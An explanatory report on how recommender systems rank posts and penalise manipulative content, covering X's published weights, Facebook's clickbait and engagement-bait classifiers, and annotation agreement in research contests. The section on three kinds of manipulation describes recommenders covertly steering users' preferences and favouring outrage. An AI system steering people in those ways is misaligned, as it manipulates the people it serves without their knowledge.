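# Penalising Manipulative Content in Recommender Systems: Objectives, Classifiers and Gaming

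## What a recommender optimises and what makes content manipulative

Recommender systems choose which items a person sees on a social media feed, video site, news aggregator or online shop. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a query (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2022), so the operator has to decide what the system should aim for. Most large platforms aim for engagement, meaning behaviour they can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares.

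Engagement often tracks what people value, but people also click on headlines that trick them and reply to posts that make them furious. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026) reported a Stanford-led study of X (formerly Twitter), which found that the platform's main feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

One possible remedy is to penalise manipulative content, roughly material that influences people by covertly exploiting their weaknesses instead of informing them. The operator trains a model to recognise such content and lowers each item's rank according to the model's score. Calculating the penalty is simple, but it is much harder to define "manipulative" and to keep the score accurate once creators' reach depends on it.

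### How a feed gets its order

X is a convenient example because in August 2026 it published the code behind its default feed, "For You", and the numbers the code uses. Like most large recommenders, the system behind the feed works in stages.

The first stage, candidate selection, is a fast search that cuts millions of posts down to a manageable pool. On X, the Thunder component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the Phoenix model finds promising posts from other accounts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). In the ranking stage, Phoenix assesses each candidate more carefully and the system sorts the pool by a single ranking score. Re-ranking then corrects problems that individual post scores don't account for, such as one author filling the whole screen. According to *A Like Is Worth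 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, with a floor of 25%. The same walk-through gives a few thousand candidates at the start, 50 posts after scoring and 35 in the finished feed. The extra 15 replace posts that a separate visibility filter removes after ranking.

The ranking score itself is a weighted sum. For each candidate, Phoenix estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on, and the system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

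S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is its weight. This form is widespread. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents that describe a formula with the same structure, in which likes, comments, plays and expected playing time each have a weight. Employees choose the weights using A/B tests (live experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a system), user surveys and their own judgement, rather than deriving them from a theory.

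The table below applies four of X's published weights, as Antipov lists them, to an imaginary post. The probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | X's weight | Probability (invented) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | +0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | +0.0250 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | +0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.0047 |
| Total | | | 0.0603 |

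X's weights multiply the chance that a specific viewer will act on a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. The developers added a comment explaining this the day after the code came out, because readers had divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so reports would barely affect a post's ranking without a very large weight.

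X also puts negative weights on muting an author (−58.8), tapping "not interested" (−43.2) and blocking (−31.2), so it already penalises some posts. But all of these weights apply to predictions about how the viewer will react, so they lower a post's score only to the extent that viewers are likely to object. This works poorly for manipulation, because a reader who spots the trick may well mute the author, but one who falls for it may copy the link and send it to a friend, which raises the score. To penalise material that people don't object to, a platform needs some other source of information about the post.

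### Subtracting a penalty

That source is usually a classifier, a model that estimates whether an item belongs to a category. Clickbait (headlines that withhold or exaggerate information to get a click) was one of the earliest targets. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how early recommenders that optimised for clicks favoured clickbait, and how companies first responded with better behavioural measures. Yahoo and Facebook looked at dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it. These simple measures could not capture even clickbait, a fairly uncontroversial concept, so most large systems moved to classifiers trained on examples labelled by hand.

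Stray and colleagues find the same routine across many kinds of unwanted content. Designers notice a problem, name a category for it, collect labelled examples, train a model, and adjust the recommender. Engineers can make the category part of what the ranking model learns to optimise, or they can track its prevalence and favour product changes that reduce it. They can also remove or re-order items when a user opens the feed.

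The simplest version of that last option takes the ranking score and subtracts a term:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ − λm

The classifier score m runs from 0 to 1, and the recommender subtracts λm from a post's engagement sum, where λ is the penalty weight. Suppose post A has an engagement sum of 0.30 and a classifier score of 0.1, while post B has an engagement sum of 0.50 and a classifier score of 0.8. With no penalty, B ranks higher. With a penalty, the scores are 0.30 − 0.1λ and 0.50 − 0.8λ, which are equal when 0.7λ = 0.20, so A overtakes B once λ exceeds about 0.29. More generally, the order flips when λ exceeds the gap in engagement divided by the gap in classifier scores.

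λ therefore sets how much engagement it takes to offset a given level of suspected manipulation. Someone has to choose its value, because the formula does not determine it. A value chosen for one platform cannot simply be reused on another, because its effect depends on the size of the engagement sum. The imaginary post in the table above scored 0.0603. If its classifier score were 0.8, a λ of 0.29 would subtract 0.23, nearly four times the post's engagement score, and the penalty would act more or less as a ban. Subtraction is only one way to use a classifier score, and the Czech internet company Seznam.cz has tested four.

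Errors in m directly affect the ranking. With λ at 0.5, post A scores 0.25 and post B scores 0.10. If the classifier wrongly gives 0.6 to a harmless post C that is as engaging as B, C scores 0.20 and ranks below the less engaging post A, and its author has no way of knowing why. If B's author rewords the post so that its classifier score falls to 0.3 but it stays as engaging, its ranking score rises to 0.35 and it returns to the top, even if its effect on readers hasn't changed.

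### Three different things called manipulation

Writers on recommender systems use "manipulation" for at least three separate problems, and a penalty on content bears on them very unevenly.

Content can manipulate its reader, as when an advertisement poses as advice from a worried friend, or a headline hints at a danger to the reader's children without revealing that there is none. A classifier that scores posts is meant to address this problem.

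People can also use content to game the ranking. Machine-learning researchers call this strategic manipulation, meaning that people change their behaviour to get a better result from a system they know is judging them. The target is the ranking system, and readers may be unharmed or not involved at all, as when someone buys automated likes. Gaming the ranking often overlaps with manipulating readers. Engagement bait, a post that asks for likes, comments or tags in order to gain reach, is mostly an attempt to game the ranking, though it may also play on the reader's guilt or loyalty. Milli and colleagues model a clickbait title as effort that a creator spends on raising the probability of a click without changing the item's value.

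Finally, a recommender can steer its users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) focus mainly on this in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asking when an AI system manipulates people without its designers intending it. In one of their examples, a system that maximises engagement nudges people into a long video series, and they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it. Every video in the series could be honest, so a classifier that scored them one at a time would penalise none of them. Penalising steering would instead require measuring how the user changes.

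The categories overlap. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that angry posts and clickbait spread partly because ranking models learn that such features bring engagement and then favour posts that have them. On that account, the author supplies the manipulative post and the recommender selects for it. They add that network effects and ordinary supply and demand probably explain some of the pattern too. They also note that optimising for long-term results, which several platforms seem to be considering partly to get away from clickbait, gives a system more opportunity to shift its users gradually, in ways that are harder to detect.

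### Four axes, and what a classifier can observe

People who label training data have no agreed definition of manipulation to work from. Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions, most of them written about humans, and found that they vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They were studying manipulation by AI systems, but the axes also apply to a post if we treat its author as the manipulator.

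**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the system's decisions, the user's state and the reward. The incentive exists if some path from decision to reward runs through the user's state. In a feed, for example, the posts shown today might change what the user comes to like, and so change what they click next month. But the incentive does not determine whether manipulation happens. A system may never learn to act on it, and a system without it may still manipulate, for instance by imitating manipulative text in its training data. Drawing the diagram also requires cleanly separating a person's beliefs from their preferences, which often can't be done.

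**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves its objective. They make no claim about consciousness. This axis is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as when a system trying things at random happens on a harmful tactic once. Under one proposed test, an action counts as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own world model and objective. Applying the test requires access to that model and objective, which in many systems exist only implicitly. There is no consensus on how to measure intent, but a definition without it would include accidents.

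**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how something is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider it a likely requirement for manipulation because it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it but does not accept it. It is less clear what the person has to be unaware of, since most people know that a feed uses an algorithm but could not say how it works. Asking people what they are aware of is also unreliable, because they tend to agree with whatever the question suggests.

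One definition of harm holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Comparing users with their earlier selves does not show this, because people change anyway, often for the better, for example by learning from the news. Users could instead be compared with how they would have developed without the recommender, but "without" might mean with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. It is also unclear whether this is the right baseline if people would have become more polarised on their own. Some researchers have proposed avoiding these judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would classify a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more as manipulative.

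A classifier that receives only the text of a post, such as "Doctors are stunned by what this woman found in her kitchen", can learn to detect that the wording leaves out the one fact a reader needs to decide whether to click. The text does not show whether the author earns money per click, or whether the author chose the wording deliberately or copied a house style. It also gives no direct evidence of harm, which depends on what happens to the reader afterwards. Even covertness is only partly visible, because some readers recognise the tactic and click anyway for fun.

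So a text classifier can detect certain techniques that often accompany manipulation, but it observes at best some traces of covertness, one of the four axes. A platform that also knows the author's history and the page behind the link can infer more about incentives, and perhaps about intent, but it cannot measure harm without following the readers. For now, m is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

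### What gets past a filter

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are target items, and recall is the share of target items that the classifier flags.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidate posts for one user's feed, 100 are manipulative. The classifier has a recall of 80%, so it flags 80 of those. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless posts, which is 45. Its precision is therefore 80 out of 125, or 64%. The platform drops every flagged post.

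| | Manipulative | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 |
| Flagged and dropped | 80 | 45 |
| Remaining | 20 | 855 |
| Relative chance of a top rank | 6 | 1 |
| Remaining × relative chance | 120 | 855 |

Manipulative posts now make up 20 of the remaining 875, or 2.3%, down from 10%. Their share of the feed can be higher, because users see only the top of the ranking and the ranker orders posts by engagement. If each manipulative post is six times as likely as a harmless one to reach the top, the remaining 20 count for as much as 120 harmless posts and take up about 12% of the feed (120 out of 975). Without the filter, manipulative posts would take up 40% (600 out of 1,500). In a feed of 35 posts, the filter cuts the number of manipulative posts from 14 to about four, but their share is still about five times what a test on the pool would suggest.

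The example assumes that the classifier misses posts at random. The result is worse if it mostly misses subtle posts and those are also the most engaging, and better if it mostly misses mild cases.

Precision depends heavily on how common manipulative posts are. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were manipulative, the same classifier would flag about 8 of them correctly and about 50 other posts wrongly, and precision would fall to roughly 14%. Platforms can trade precision against recall by moving the threshold at which they flag a post. X has a spam label tuned for high recall, so it accepts more false alarms. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the same post can be left out of recommendations to people who don't follow its author and still reach followers, who asked to see it and would lose more from a mistake.

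The ranker in the example has moved up the posts the classifier missed, even though nobody has yet tried to evade the classifier. This is a mild form of proxy gaming, which means improving the proxy without improving what it stands for. The ranker can do this just by sorting, and creators or a model in training can do it by adapting. The general principle is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about any system that learns from proxies for what users want.

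Suppose the creators in the example learn which phrases trigger a flag and reword their posts, and recall drops from 80% to 50%. Fifty manipulative posts remain in the pool, and their share of the feed rises from 12% to 26%. But the number of flagged posts falls from 125 to 95, so a manager who tracks that number could easily conclude that the problem is shrinking. The classifier would also still achieve 80% recall on the old labelled test set, because nobody has reworded the posts in it.

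One defence is to keep the classifier secret. X's August release left out the systems that use Grok, its in-house language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The company said this was to prevent evasion and spam, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. At the same time, X began a pilot that lets the users of some established accounts, chosen at random, check which visibility labels it has applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. Honest users can use this to find out why their reach has dropped, but spammers with an eligible account could also use it to work out which of their posts got through.

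## Facebook's classifiers for clickbait, engagement bait and posts "bad for the world"

In August 2014, Facebook announced that it would show less clickbait in News Feed, its main feed. When the company surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article (El-Arini and Tang, 2014, *News Feed FYI*).

At this stage, Facebook identified clickbait using the behavioural measures described earlier rather than its wording. It looked at how long people stayed away after clicking a link, and how the number of clicks compared with likes, comments and shares. A quick return to the feed, or many clicks with few reactions, suggested that readers had not found what they wanted.

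Both signals can mislead. Digiday pointed out that measuring reading time might hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently, because a reader can finish a short news item in seconds. A publisher could also improve its ratio of likes to clicks by asking readers for likes. Because both signals depend on what people do after clicking, Facebook could collect them only from readers who had already fallen for the headline.

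### Learning the phrases of clickbait

*Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) reports that the 2014 change helped, but that many Pages (the public profiles of publishers, businesses and celebrities) still relied on clickbait. Facebook therefore added a classifier in August 2016. Facebook staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait because they withheld information needed to understand what the article was about, or exaggerated the article and created misleading expectations. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" leaves out who tripped, and "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates because apples are only bad for people who eat too many every day. The staff checked each other's labels.

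The system then looked for phrases that are common in clickbait headlines and absent from others, much as many email spam filters do. In an invented example, "you'll never believe" appears in 200 of 10,000 clickbait headlines and 2 of 10,000 ordinary ones. In a pool with equal numbers of both, about 99% of the headlines with that phrase would be clickbait.

This method is better suited to detecting headlines that withhold information than headlines that exaggerate. Headlines that withhold information often use stock phrases, but whether a headline exaggerates depends on the article behind it, and sometimes on facts about its subject. A list of phrases won't catch a plainly worded headline that misrepresents its article.

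Facebook applied the penalty to sources as well as headlines. Links from Pages or web domains that consistently posted clickbait would appear lower in the feed, until the Page stopped posting it. Judging a source over many posts makes individual errors less important. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of clickbait and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary headlines, and the platform demotes any Page with more than half of its last 20 headlines flagged. A Page that posts only clickbait will have about 16 flagged, and a Page that posts none will have about one. If the errors are independent, the second Page will almost never be demoted. But the errors may not be independent, because a harmless house style could trigger the classifier repeatedly.

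Page-level demotion also makes rewording a single headline less useful. However, it lowers the reach of a clickbait publisher's honest articles, and a publisher that carefully mixes clickbait with honest articles can stay under the threshold. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, Facebook began to target individual posts too in May 2017, and split withholding and exaggeration into separate signals, which it expected to catch more kinds of clickbait. It also began extending the system to other languages. In *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (2017), Facebook repeated its 2016 prediction that most Pages would see no significant change.

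### Asking for likes

In December 2017 Facebook turned to tackling engagement bait, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" (Silverman and Huang, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*).

According to the marketing blog Revive Social, the original announcement distinguished five types of engagement bait: posts that pressure people to react, vote, share, tag or comment. Facebook's staff had reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to detect the different types, roughly ten times as many examples as the clickbait classifier had needed.

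Facebook would not demote posts asking for help, advice or recommendations, such as a report of a missing child, a fundraiser or a request for travel tips. This exemption makes the classifier's task harder because "please share this" can appear both in an appeal for a missing child and in a post written only to gain reach, so the classifier has to distinguish requests by their purpose.

Facebook started demoting individual posts that week. It phased in stricter demotions over several weeks for Pages that repeatedly used engagement bait, so that publishers had time to adapt. Warning publishers makes more sense here than for most kinds of manipulation, because the penalty has achieved its aim if a Page stops asking for likes. The risk is that the Page finds another way of asking that the model doesn't recognise.

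The system began with posts in English and covered 23 languages by June 2018. In November 2018 Facebook started demoting comments that contained engagement bait, and in January 2019 it added videos with bait in the audio. Silverman and Huang don't give a reason for these extensions in their updates. Creators may have moved their requests to places the model did not check, or Facebook may just have been extending the system as its engineers had time.

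In March 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, also announced measures to automatically detect and demote "watchbait" videos, according to BetaNews' *Meta is clamping down on irritating 'watchbait' videos on Facebook* (2022). The titles or descriptions of these videos exaggerate or leave out key details to get people to watch to the end.

### How much a demotion took away

The announcements of 2016 and 2017 give neither the classifiers' error rates nor the size of the penalties. Leaked documents later showed that Facebook could halve the score of a post its systems judged to be bad, according to Nieman Lab (2021). That pushed most such posts far down the feed, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion.

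Subtracting λm, the penalty described earlier, takes the same amount from a popular post as from an obscure one with the same classifier score. Halving the score takes more from the popular post, but it can only move a post below competitors that had at least half its original score. A post with a score of 100 falls below one with 60, but a post with a score of a billion still has 500 million after halving and stays at the top if its competitors score in the thousands. The penalty could therefore have the least effect on the posts that spread furthest.

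### The "bad for the world" experiments

Clickbait and engagement bait are fairly narrow categories. In 2020 a team at Facebook tried something much broader, as *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported in the New York Times that November. Facebook had surveyed users about whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad", which alarmed some employees.

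The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and used it to demote those posts. The experiments were called "P(Bad for the World)", where P presumably stands for probability, so the prediction served as m in the penalty formula.

The survey had no question about manipulation. People may call a post bad for the world because it is deceptive, cruel, or perhaps an accurate report of something terrible. They can also miss manipulation that works on them. The survey labels reflected users' objections more closely than the clickbait labels, which staff assigned using written criteria, but were harder to interpret.

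In early tests, the demotion reduced the visibility of objectionable posts. It also reduced sessions, the number of times users opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. An internal summary reviewed by the Times read, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved that version.

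| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts demoted | A smaller set | A larger set |
| Strength of demotion | Stronger | Weaker |
| Objectionable posts in feeds | Fewer | More than in the first version |
| Sessions | Fell | No reduction |
| Outcome | Team tried a different approach | Approved |

Roose and colleagues give no figures, so we don't know how much sessions fell. The team also weakened the penalty and changed which posts were demoted at the same time. The weaker penalty probably explains why sessions held up, but we can't isolate its effect from the reported results.

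The fall in sessions also does not show that users were worse off. They may have visited less because the feed had become duller. But if some of the demoted posts had been drawing people back by making them angry or anxious, fewer visits could be a sign that the change was working. Session counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a company that earns money from visits has a reason to avoid the fall in either case.

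### Who chooses the penalty weight

Facebook was apparently willing to give up almost no engagement for this penalty, at least as measured by sessions. Engineers trained the classifier and designed the tests, but Facebook approved a version that did not reduce how often people came back. Facebook therefore used engagement to decide how strong the penalty could be, even though the penalty was meant to correct for engagement.

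Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told the Times that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the newspaper had no authority over decisions. His statement doesn't rule out usage as one factor. According to the internal summary, Facebook tried another approach because sessions fell, but the summary doesn't show what else the people who approved the second version considered.

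Facebook gave news publishers secret scores for "news ecosystem quality", which normally played a minor role in ranking. A few days after the US presidential election of 2020, as false claims of fraud spread, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give these scores more weight. CNN, NPR and other large news outlets became more visible, while highly partisan Pages became less so. Only the weight changed, so the classifiers did not need retraining. Some employees wanted to keep the new setting, but Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

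Facebook also limited where it used some classifiers. Employees had built one for "hate bait", posts that don't strictly break the rules on hate speech but provoke many hateful comments. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told the Times that Facebook restricted it to groups after the policy team found that using it on Pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, arguing that the detector could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that bad actors could reduce a Page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments. Whatever the company's motives, this is a real problem with any penalty based on other people's reactions, because almost anyone can leave a hateful comment under someone else's post, whereas clickbait publishers write their own headlines.

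### Did the bait go away?

Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022) reported improvements from tests of new ways to reduce clickbait, engagement bait and spam, but warned that spam operators were adapting to evade detection. Three months later, in November 2022, Facebook's head of integrity, Stepanov (2022), wrote in *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* that the company had improved how it reduced highly viral engagement bait and had added spacing rules to stop several posts identified as engagement bait from appearing in a row. These rules work at the re-ranking stage, so they change the order of the feed without requiring a larger penalty on each post.

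Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, independently checked the same lists of Facebook's most viewed content. *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* found that 17.5% of the top content that quarter broke Facebook's own policies. In the next quarter, Allen found only one link that probably broke them, but *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3* reported no significant change in overall quality. Less of the content was unoriginal, but more of it came through networks of accounts, groups and Pages that repeatedly posted the same material.

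Allen suspected that the violations had disappeared because Facebook had cleaned up one network of groups, which had spread links from hacked accounts and was already rebuilding. If so, their disappearance was weak evidence that ranking had improved. A public list of 20 items is also easier to improve than the whole feed, and Allen cited Wall Street Journal reporting that, by Facebook's internal measures, the top 20 items were free of low-quality content while the top 100 and top 500 were not.

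The suspicious link also shows why people work so hard to evade detection. It used cloaking, showing different pages to different visitors. Someone who pasted the address into a browser saw a picture gallery without ads, but a visitor from Facebook landed on another site with 40 or more. Allen estimated that, at a typical rate of $5 per thousand ad views, each visitor could earn the site about 20 cents, enough to pay Facebook Pages 5 to 10 cents for every click they sent. In September 2022, the last month of the quarter he was studying, Meta dropped its guideline on demoting links to suspected cloaking sites and said it no longer reduced their distribution. Allen thought this link probably violated a separate policy on diverting traffic.

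His checks covered originality, anonymity and spam networks, but not clickbait or engagement bait. Stepanov gave no figures for how much of either people saw before and after the changes. Neither account is enough to tell whether Facebook's classifiers greatly reduced both or publishers mostly found other wording. The clearest signs that bait changed form are Meta's own descriptions of spammers adapting and its separate measures against watchbait.

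### What Meta demotes now

Clickbait and engagement bait were still on Meta's list of demoted content in 2026. Meta's *Clickbait Links* defines clickbait as posts that lure people into clicking a link by creating misleading expectations. Withholding information is now one way of doing this, along with sensational phrases, capital letters and excessive exclamation marks.

The definition in Meta's *Engagement Bait* covers explicit requests for votes, shares, comments, tags, likes or other reactions. It exempts requests made for specific purposes, such as finding missing people or raising money. It also exempts posts that ask people to show whether they support an issue. This exemption could be quite wide, because "like this if you oppose the new stadium" may get as many likes as the post about Aries.

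In January 2025, Meta executive Joel Kaplan announced that the company was ending most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and would require greater confidence for the rest. He did not say at the time which demotions would end, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. The announcement concerned suspected violations, whereas Facebook allows clickbait but limits its reach.

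Meta also logs changes to its demotion rules. Between March 2022 and July 2025 it removed 23 guidelines and merged three others into one, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. Fourteen of the removals came in July 2025, including the rules on sites overloaded with advertisements, unoriginal news articles and sensationalist health content. For many earlier removals, Meta said it no longer demoted the material. It gave no reason for 13 of the 14 removals in July 2025, so those demotions may have ended or may continue without a published rule. In July 2026, a British version of Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still listed low-quality comments and links to sites covered with advertisements among the content Meta demotes, although Meta had removed the guidelines on both a year earlier.

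The strength of a demotion can now depend on how often someone has broken the rules and the confidence level of the system's prediction, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. Meta personalises the ranking of "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking the rules, and shows fewer of them to people who prefer not to see them.

Users have also had some control over the penalty weight λ. In November 2024, Meta described settings that let people strengthen many demotions or turn them off. However, people who enjoy clickbait can turn off their protection from it, and those who never open the settings keep Meta's default. The British page lacks the passage on these settings, so it is unclear whether they are still available everywhere.

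Even a perfect classifier for clickbait links would now affect little of what people see on Facebook. Posts with a link to an outside site accounted for 1.3% of US feed views in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.1% in the second, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Demotion may account for a small part of this low share, since it keeps some links out of view. Almost all other views are of text, pictures and video posted directly on Facebook, which a rule about misleading links does not cover. Meta removed its guideline on low-quality videos in October 2023 and said it no longer demoted them, though it is unclear from its log whether that category had included watchbait.

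## How manipulative techniques are labelled and detected in text

Facebook's announcements gave no error rates for its classifiers, so outsiders could not tell how many posts the company missed or wrongly demoted. Academic researchers work more openly, and have held public contests, known as shared tasks, on clickbait, propaganda and persuasion. The organisers release labelled texts, teams build detectors, and the organisers score every detector on the same hidden test. The results show fairly clearly how well software can copy people's labels, and how often people disagree about those labels.

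### From codebook to test score

Researchers building a detector start with a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples. Annotators use it to label a sample of texts. Usually at least two people label each text, and the researchers measure how often they agree, then settle disagreements by discussion, voting or averaging. They train a model on some of the labelled texts and keep the rest for testing. Ideally the test texts come from sources that aren't in the training data, because otherwise a model can do well by recognising a publisher's style instead of the technique.

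Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two people who label at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 headlines, each calls 30 of them clickbait, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on about 58 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers use Fleiss' kappa when there are more than two annotators, and gamma when annotators mark passages of varying length. Values from different measures can't be compared directly.

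Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a misleading measure of a detector when most texts are harmless. The main training set for a 2017 contest on clickbait had 3.1 ordinary posts for every clickbait post, according to Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2017) in *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts*. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 76% of the time on that set. One contest entry caught only 1.2% of the clickbait and still reached an accuracy of 76.4%, as Potthast and Hagen (2018) report in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*.

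Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. That entry had an F1 of 0.02.

### What the annotators judged

Clickbait is a matter of degree, since anyone who posts a link wants people to click it. Potthast and Hagen therefore had five crowdworkers grade each of 38,517 tweets from 27 large news publishers on a four-point scale: not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. Teams then built detectors to predict the average grade as a number between 0 and 1, which a recommender could use as the classifier score m.

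Averaging the raters' grades hides disagreement between them. If the four grades count as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, a tweet scores 0.33 when all five raters call it slightly clickbaiting, but also when two grade it "not", two "slightly" and one "heavily". Subtracting λm would penalise both tweets equally, even though the raters agreed only on the first. One team improved its results by having its system predict the spread of the grades as well as their average.

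Many early propaganda detectors learned from labels for whole news outlets, so every article from a propagandistic outlet counted as propaganda. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) object that such outlets also publish objective articles, sometimes to gain credibility, and that respected outlets occasionally push an agenda. Their professional annotators spent 395 hours marking the exact passages in 451 articles that used any of 18 techniques, such as appeals to fear or attacks on a straw man.

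Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) built on this collection for *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, part of a long-running series of language-processing contests. They merged or dropped the rarest techniques, which left 14.

| | Clickbait Challenge 2017 | SemEval-2020 Task 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | Whole tweet | Passage in a news article |
| Labels | Four grades | 14 techniques |
| Size | 38,517 tweets | 536 articles with 8,981 marked passages |
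| Agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa 0.21 | Gamma 0.24 and 0.28 in two pairs, using the original 18 techniques |
| Best F1 | 0.68 | 0.52 for finding passages, 0.64 for naming the technique |

Other collections use different units. In SemEval-2023 Task 3, annotators used 23 techniques, and detectors had to label each paragraph of news articles in nine languages. MentalManip contains 4,000 film dialogues, which suits manipulation that builds over several turns without any single line looking suspicious. For *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025), media experts labelled 9,557 posts from Ukrainian Telegram channels. These posts are closer to a social media feed than news articles or film scripts are.

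### One sentence, two annotators

Two hypothetical annotators, Ana and Ben, apply the propaganda codebook to an invented sentence: "Either the council closes this death-trap bridge tonight, or our children will pay with their lives." They must mark the shortest passage that contains a technique, use more than one label where necessary, and ignore their own feelings about the message.

| Passage | Ana | Ben |
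|---|---|---|
| "death-trap" | Loaded language | Name calling |
| The whole sentence | Black-and-white fallacy | No label |
| "our children will pay with their lives" | Appeal to fear | Appeal to fear and exaggeration, but only on "pay with their lives" |

Both labels for "death-trap" are defensible. Loaded language means words with strong emotional implications, and name calling includes labelling something as an object of fear.

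The black-and-white fallacy means presenting two options as the only ones when more exist. Ana assumes the council could also impose a weight limit or repair the bridge, while Ben thinks a bridge about to collapse has to close. They can't tell from the sentence who is right. The codebook's designers included only techniques that annotators could judge without looking anything up, but Ana and Ben would need an engineer's report. They would also need one to judge Ben's exaggeration label.

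The annotators of the 2019 collection disagreed mostly because one of them had overlooked a passage. When Da San Martino and colleagues compared only which passages were marked, agreement (measured by gamma) was 0.30 and 0.34 for the two pairs of annotators. It fell only slightly when the technique also had to match. The annotators then discussed every case with a third person and kept 5,921 (53%) of the 11,122 passages that only one annotator had spotted. Even a trained reader working alone therefore misses many passages that others would accept on reflection.

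### How the codebook changes agreement

A codebook that captures manipulation more closely can be harder to apply. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) compared two codebooks for propaganda in tweets. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.31 when they had to identify the writer's intent, which corresponds to one of the four axes of manipulation, and 0.59 when they used an existing codebook with simpler categories. They disagreed about intent mainly because several intents were plausible at once.

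Annotators also agree more on broad categories than on narrow ones. For *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators chose a broad category for each tweet and then the single most important specific technique. They agreed moderately on the categories and less consistently on the techniques, partly because many tweets had several segments that fitted different techniques. Agreement on clickbait also rose, from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.36, when Potthast and Hagen merged the four grades into two. Trained experts had reached 0.35 on an earlier collection, so using crowdworkers probably wasn't the cause of the low agreement.

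Annotators can reach high agreement, but this may reflect a convention shared within their team. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), several teams labelled news posts for propaganda. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024) reports an average kappa of about 0.70 among one team's ten annotators. Across the contest, however, kappa was on average 21 points higher between people in the same team than between people in different teams. A platform that trains its classifier on one team's labels would adopt that team's convention, and an equally careful team might have flagged different posts.

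The choice of annotators also affects the labels. In preliminary experiments, Da San Martino and colleagues found that the average crowdworker was unlikely to label a clearly propagandistic text as propaganda if it expressed views the worker shared, so the team used professional annotators. Facebook trained its "bad for the world" model on ordinary users' survey answers, which may have had a similar bias.

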